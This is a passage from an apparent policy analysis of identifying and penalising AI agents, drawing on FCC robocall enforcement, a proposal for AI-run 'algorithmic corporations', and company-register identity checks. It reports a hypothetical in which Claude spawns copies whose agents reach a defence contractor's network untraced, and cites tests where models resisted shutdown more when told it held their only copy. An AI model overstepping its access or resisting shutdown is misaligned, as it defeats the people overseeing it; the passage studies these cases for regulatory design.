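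According to Telecompetitor, the settlement also allows Lingo to give an A only when it supplied the caller's number itself. Lingo must check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records. The League of Women Voters and several New Hampshire residents also sued Lingo, so a carrier that signs carelessly may have to defend itself against victims as well as the regulator.

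These penalties matter because carriers earn money from the calls they sign. Numeracle told the FCC that carriers are paid for the volume of traffic, regardless of its integrity. This gives them a reason to skip checks, and an agent registrar paid for each registration would have the same reason.

The industry's signing standard also let each carrier decide what gives a customer the right to use a number. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a stricter rule, much like the terms of Lingo's settlement. A carrier could give a call an A if it had assigned the number itself or if the caller presented a certificate from the company that assigned it. The FCC also asked whether carriers should be liable when they "knew or should have known" that another company was sending them illegal calls.

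Liability may work well because a small number of carriers handle most of the illegal calls. In a sample analysed by ZipDX, a company that works on robocalls, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of them. But a fine deters only a carrier that has money and intends to stay in business. Someone who sets up a small carrier just to send robocalls can abandon it when the fine arrives.

### The 2025 removals

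The FCC can also remove a carrier from the database, a penalty that doesn't depend on collecting money. Bercu (2025), who directs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that this power "gives real teeth" to the system.

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain why they should keep them. On 6 August 2025 the FCC (2025) removed the first 185 companies, which had apparently taken part in illegal campaigns or failed to help investigators. On 25 August the FCC (2025) removed more than 1,200 others for failing to keep their entries accurate. The two groups made up about 13.7% of all entries, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). Other carriers had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from the second group.

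The removals probably affected robocalls less than their number suggests. When STI-GA compared the FCC's December list with its own register, it found only 52 companies that might have to lose their signing rights. By the end of 2025, only seven had faced revocation after losing their database entries. Most of the companies on the list apparently had no signing credentials of their own, and some may have carried very few calls.

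STI-GA reports that several companies quickly filed again after correcting their paperwork, which the rules allow. Others had let one entry lapse because they had a second, perhaps under the name of an affiliate or owner.

It is less clear how many robocallers came back under new names, because there seems to be no public count that matches removed companies with later entries. But the Industry Traceback Group told the FCC that it had identified groups of carriers that appeared to be "alter egos" of the same business. In 2025 it was finding 30 or more new carriers in its traces each month. Some database entries used stolen company identities. Impostors also registered web domains resembling those of real carriers, probably to get past other carriers' checks.

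ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, also complained to the FCC about banned companies that reappear as new ones. Banned companies can therefore get round the database by re-registering through a new company, though nobody knows how common this is. More than 550 carriers joined the signing system in 2025, but most probably did so because a new rule required carriers to use their own certificates.

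STI-GA has acted much more readily over money than over false signatures. In 2025 it revoked the tokens of 99 carriers that hadn't paid their fees and another 99 that hadn't supplied revenue data. The FCC says STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. Some carriers faced complaints about improper signing, but they corrected the problem and kept or regained their tokens.

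The FCC has continued to remove carriers. In October 2026 it banned Mexico IP Phone for deceptive and illegal methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). In November it cut off eight more carriers for ignoring requests to trace calls. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) puts the total since January 2025 at more than 1,400, which suggests few removals since August 2025.

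### What carries over to agents

A robocaller needs a carrier to reach an American phone, and that carrier needs other carriers to accept its calls, but an agent can send a request to a website over any internet connection. If a registrar revokes an agent's credential, the agent can often continue without one, and no rule requires websites to turn it away. Robocalls still number in the billions even though the FCC had much more power over carriers than any agent registrar has over agents, so a voluntary agent register will probably achieve less.

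Web signatures have a technical advantage over signed calls, because the web has no old telephone circuits to strip them out. A shop can reliably check a signed request and could start refusing unsigned agents immediately, whereas the FCC is only now proposing to stop carriers from accepting unsigned internet calls. But a shop can't always tell when an unsigned request comes from an agent.

The three levels of confidence would be worth copying. A signature on an agent's request could show whether the signer had checked a passport, a company record or only an email address. Carriers' experience suggests that many signers would claim the highest level unless somebody audited them and penalized them for false claims.

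Tracing may be the most useful part to copy. When Marta's booking passed through a chain of agents, no company in the chain had a duty to say where the order came from. A law could require companies that run agents to keep records of where orders came from and answer an investigator within a day, as phone carriers must. This wouldn't require registering every agent, and it would help even where the signature was missing or false. But the trace would stop at the first company that couldn't be found or wouldn't answer, and the law would need another way to penalize companies that don't answer, because there is no phone network to cut them off from.

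The FCC also argues that it is more practical to vet about 11,000 carriers than the customers behind 471 million phone lines. Regulators could similarly concentrate on the companies that sign for millions of agents. But an agent farm can sign for itself, just as a robocaller can set up its own carrier. Unlike the robocaller, the farm doesn't need another carrier to accept its traffic.

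## Companies run by AI agents, and the record of company registers

The FCC could make Lingo pay because Lingo was a company with money and a business to protect. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies too. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have a human owner and its own property, but AI agents would run it.

### Which human, and which AI

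Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out cheap Qwen agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. One of the connections was approved by an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, and nobody admits to running that agent.

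The FBI would want to know which person was behind that agent. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, and Chan and colleagues' agent IDs and most KYA schemes are meant to establish it. "Thick" identity means knowing which AI actor did it. An actor may be any group of models, copies and sub-agents that pursues the same goals over time.

They argue that thin identity won't be enough because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. They want the law to penalise the AI itself, just as it punishes a shop assistant who commits murder rather than relying on lawsuits against the shop. The AI doesn't need to be conscious for this to work, as long as it changes course when a penalty makes an action worse for its goals.

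A penalty has to fall on the right AI to deter it. If a court always punishes one identical twin for what the other does, the guilty twin has no reason to stop, unless the two care about each other. Copies of an AI might or might not care about each other in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models treat their copies as part of themselves.

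### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Suppose Samir sets up an A-corp with $5,000 to buy and resell used furniture. A public register records him as the owner, and an AI manager receives the A-corp's secret key. The manager permits one sub-agent to browse listings and a second to spend up to $100 at a time. When the second sub-agent offers $80 for a chair, the seller checks its signed permission against the register.

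Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act. If the chair was stolen, the A-corp can't blame a sub-agent, because the sub-agent doesn't exist in law. This provides thin identity, since the signature can be traced to the A-corp and, through the register, to Samir. An A-corp's certificate can cover any number of running copies and outlasts them all, whereas an agent ID labels just one copy.

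Samir would normally risk only the $5,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still make Samir pay personally if he gave the A-corp too little money for its business, mixed its money with his own, used it for fraud or told it to do something wrong.

The certificate would also make an agent farm easier to spot. If 50 reviewers on a hotel site sign with the same certificate, the site can see that they belong to one party. To look independent, the reviewers would need 50 A-corps, each with a different owner if anyone compared the names in the register.

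### The argument from scarce resources

Arbel and colleagues don't try to work out which AI systems share goals. They expect A-corps to sort this out themselves:

1. An AI agent pursues some goal.
2. Almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power, without which the agent can't run.
3. Agents hold those resources through A-corps.
4. Courts can take an A-corp's property when it causes harm.
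5. The AI with the key therefore has reason to avoid causing harm, and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
6. A-corps that share control carelessly lose their money and close, so the survivors behave like single agents.

The argument is strongest for an agent that runs a business for years. An agent with one job to finish by Friday has little use for money afterwards, so the prospect of a lawsuit next spring may not deter it. Many of a farm's agents would have short jobs like this.

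The third step depends on keeping agents from getting resources elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that sell computing power to prefer A-corps, which they can sue, and to leave other agents "effectively unbanked". But resellers of Claude accounts already take cryptocurrency and don't ask buyers who they are, and anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The human operator of a farm can also pay for computing power directly, so emptying an A-corp wouldn't stop its agents.

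The threat in the fourth step is also only as large as the A-corp's property. Suppose a harmful act gains the A-corp *G* and causes damage *D*, the chance of having to pay is *q*, and the A-corp owns *A*. Judged by money alone, the threat deters the act only if

*G* < *q* × min(*D*, *A*).

Suppose the act gains $4,000 and causes $80,000 of damage, and victims win half the time. An A-corp with $100,000 has an expected loss of $40,000, so it should refrain. Samir's A-corp has an expected loss of only $2,500, so the act is profitable on average. The owner can also keep *A* low. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might pay out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp.

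The last step, in which badly run A-corps fail, takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime. It also favours A-corps that make money, which could include those that cheat without being caught.

Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties, to show that AI responds to incentives. The simulation can show that a model reacts to a penalty described to it, but an agent in the middle of a real task would have to notice the legal risk itself and guess how likely a lawsuit was.

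### Why they want a mandatory register

Some businesses would ask for an A-corp certificate even if no law required it, so that they know whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary checks wouldn't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an agent's vehicle has no chance to check the agent's certificate beforehand. Agents can lie about their credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymous partners. Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and ignorance gives them an excuse.

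Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require any agent taking significant public actions to use a registered A-corp. Like Hadfield, they would also require businesses to check the agent's credentials, and they suggest that a business that fails to check could share liability for any harm the agent causes. Unregistered agents could lose access to banks and payment services, and anyone who presented a false credential could face criminal penalties. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

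The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worries that such companies would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country can require companies to follow its rules before giving them access to its customers and computing power.

All of this relies on the register listing the right owner. Governments have tried for decades to find out who owns ordinary companies, with mixed results.

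### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most are legal, but criminals use them to hold money and sign contracts without revealing who is in charge. International rules require that the authorities be able to find the real owner, and many countries rely on company formation firms to check their customers.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms did so. Around 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were in the United States. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit liability, reduce taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked which identity documents he would need.

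The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email. Some consultants seemed harmless, while others came from countries with high corruption and worked in government procurement, or had possible links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money to avoid the checks.

Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. One firm told a customer with a possible terrorist link that it could register the company anonymously for an extra $25. Mentioning the rules didn't make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

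These percentages leave out firms that didn't reply, some of which may have been avoiding a customer they found suspicious. The study also recorded only what firms offered by email, and some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

Tax havens did better than rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In several countries that regulate company-formation firms, the firms almost always asked for identity documents, which is the best evidence here that a duty to check can work. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, which again found that firms in rich countries complied less.

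Stricter rules don't seem to have solved the problem. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives early results from a repeat of the study in 2020 and 2021, which made 5,400 approaches to a larger pool of firms. It found no apparent improvement and possibly a decline, although many countries had tightened their laws between the two studies. It also quotes one firm's description of a company as "A person you control… yet cannot be held accountable for its actions", which is what LoPucki fears an A-corp would be.

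### The American retreat from ownership reporting

Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as an example of a law about identifiable owners. The act required companies in the United States to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. According to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*, reporting under the 2021 law was due to begin in 2024, but court challenges disrupted it. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies under an interim rule.

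The exemption is now permanent. The U.S. Treasury announced the final rule on 11 August in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) and said FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. The rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

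The Treasury argues that the old rule burdened millions of law-abiding businesses, and an agent register would face the same objection. State records supply little of the missing ownership information. Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company by naming a contact for legal papers, without naming an owner. If A-corps had to disclose their owners and ordinary companies didn't, an agent farm would have an obvious reason to put an ordinary company's name on its agents' accounts.

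### The first year of checks at Companies House

On 18 November 2025, by contrast, Britain's company register, Companies House, began requiring directors and "people with significant control" to verify their identities. People with significant control are those who own or control a company, the British equivalent of beneficial owners. Existing companies joined the scheme gradually over a year.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had complied with the identity verification rules by their first anniversary. The checks covered more than 12 million appointments and led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives the exact share on 11 November as 88.1%, with another 11.4%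 moving towards compliance or enforcement.

Owners were slower than directors to verify their identities. By the end of June, 55% of directors but only 42% of people with significant control had done so, according to Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). Some owners had slightly later deadlines, which may explain part of the difference.

These figures measure compliance and don't show whether fraud has fallen. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* looks for signs of invented directors among companies that have stopped filing. A company can't submit its annual statement until every director has verified their identity, and the number of companies between one and twelve months late with the statement rose by 138.5% in a year. Shareflo found 33,675 newly overdue companies with at least one director who showed no sign of having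 verified.

That is about 1% of the companies Shareflo examined. Some of those directors may not exist, but others may have forgotten or abandoned the business. Shareflo, which sells compliance software, says its analysis doesn't prove fraud at any particular company.

The penalties so far have been small. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes its first convictions, in September. Three directors paid fines of £80 to £307, plus costs, for identity verification offences and late filing. Two had verified late, and the third had let one of them act as a director without verifying. All three were real people whom the authorities could find, and none was convicted of fraud.

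### Directors for hire

A straw director can pass the new check with a genuine passport. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes a British woman it calls Donna, who advertised the work to her friends on Facebook at £450 a time. It links her to 23 companies. She typically served as director for a few months before someone in the Philippines replaced her.

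The companies were part of a scheme to claim tax incentives they weren't entitled to. The tax authority had limited the incentives to companies with British directors, so the organisers hired some. Donna also declared that she controlled the companies, which wasn't true, though she probably knew nothing about the fraud.

In February 2025 Tax Policy Associates predicted that identity checks would lead fraudsters to hire more people like her. The Companies House figures can't test this, because a company with a straw director counts as compliant.

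Other straw directors are sympathetic figures who would be hard to prosecute. ICAEW's *Corporate cuckooing highlights flaws in Companies House reform* describes two companies that charged pensioners for computer repairs they didn't need. The Insolvency Service believed the companies operated from India, but the register listed very elderly people as directors, including one aged 88.

If one A-corp with its own owner cost £450, a farm would pay £450,000 for 1,000 of them, more than ten times the price of 1,000 iris credentials in Singapore.

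### When finding the owner doesn't help

Suppose Samir's A-corp also rents a delivery robot, which knocks down a pedestrian and leaves her with $80,000 in medical bills. The register correctly names Samir as the person who controls the A-corp.

She may still recover only the $5,000 in the A-corp. A court might make Samir pay more if he had deliberately left the company short of money. But that helps her only if he has money, and a straw owner who signed up for £450 probably doesn't.

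If Samir lives abroad, the pedestrian may have to ask a second court to enforce the judgment. Tax Policy Associates argues that a foreign director whose company commits fraud "will in practice face no adverse consequences", because fines are easy to ignore and prosecution is unrealistic.

Samir might also have done nothing wrong. If he set sensible limits and nobody could have predicted the accident, he may owe nothing under ordinary negligence law. Arbel and colleagues point out that punishing him wouldn't have prevented it. That is a reasonable point about deterrence, although an owner who has to pay for every accident might run fewer robots. But if Samir owes nothing, the pedestrian is left with bills that the A-corp can't cover.

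### Paying victims without relying on the owner

A register could require each A-corp to leave a deposit that the owner can't withdraw while it operates. Similarly, the United States requires freight brokers to keep a bond or trust fund of $75,000 for unpaid claims. A deposit increases *A*, the amount an A-corp can lose. In the earlier example, Samir's A-corp stood to gain $4,000 and had an even chance of having to pay, so it needed more than $8,000 at risk. Adding a deposit of a little over $3,000 to what it already had at risk would be enough to deter it.

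But the same deposit would pay the pedestrian only about $8,000 of her $80,000 loss, because a deposit large enough to deter a harmful act can be much smaller than the damage the act causes.

Deposits work well against agent farms because honest users get them back. At $1,000 for each identity, a farm with 1,000 identities would need $1 million to start. If it lost each deposit after 26 days, it would pay about $38,000 a day, while an honest owner would only have to do without $1,000 for a while. But many hobbyists couldn't spare that much, and an independent party would have to decide when an owner should lose the deposit.

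Compulsory insurance could pay the whole $80,000, even if Samir was poor or abroad, provided the policy covered accidents without fault. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes also has reason to check who controls the agent and what limits it has.

Agents are hard to insure because there are few past claims to guide the price. One faulty model could also cause thousands of accidents on the same day, while car accidents are mostly independent of one another. Ordinary policies often exclude deliberate harm, so the law would have to require insurers to pay fraud victims first and then seek repayment from the owner.

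A farm could also run agents without insurance. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers and of hit-and-run drivers nobody can trace. A similar fund for agents could compensate victims even when nobody can find the agent's owner, and everyone who had bought insurance would pay for it. The claimant would still have to show that an agent caused the harm, which is harder than showing that a car did.

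Lawmakers could instead make businesses pay for losses caused by agents they let in. Britain already applies this idea to bank fraud. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to refund customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000, with the receiving bank paying half. If a money mule opened the receiving account, the victim doesn't need to find the mule or the person behind the fraud. The receiving bank has money, is easy to find and can improve its checks.

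Tax Policy Associates suggests that if foreign straw directors became common, Britain could require every foreign director to appoint a British agent covered by money-laundering rules. The same requirement could apply to an A-corp with a foreign owner, but a victim could collect from the agent only if the agent were liable for the A-corp's debts as well as for its own paperwork.

This approach suits payments and contracts best, because a bank or shop has to accept the agent before the agent can do any damage. It wouldn't help the pedestrian unless the law also made the company that rented out the robot responsible. It also suits online speech poorly, because American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The hotel falsely reported to have bedbugs probably couldn't sue the review site. If Congress removed that protection for posts by agents, a small forum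 that couldn't tell which posts came from agents might have to check every user or stop accepting comments.
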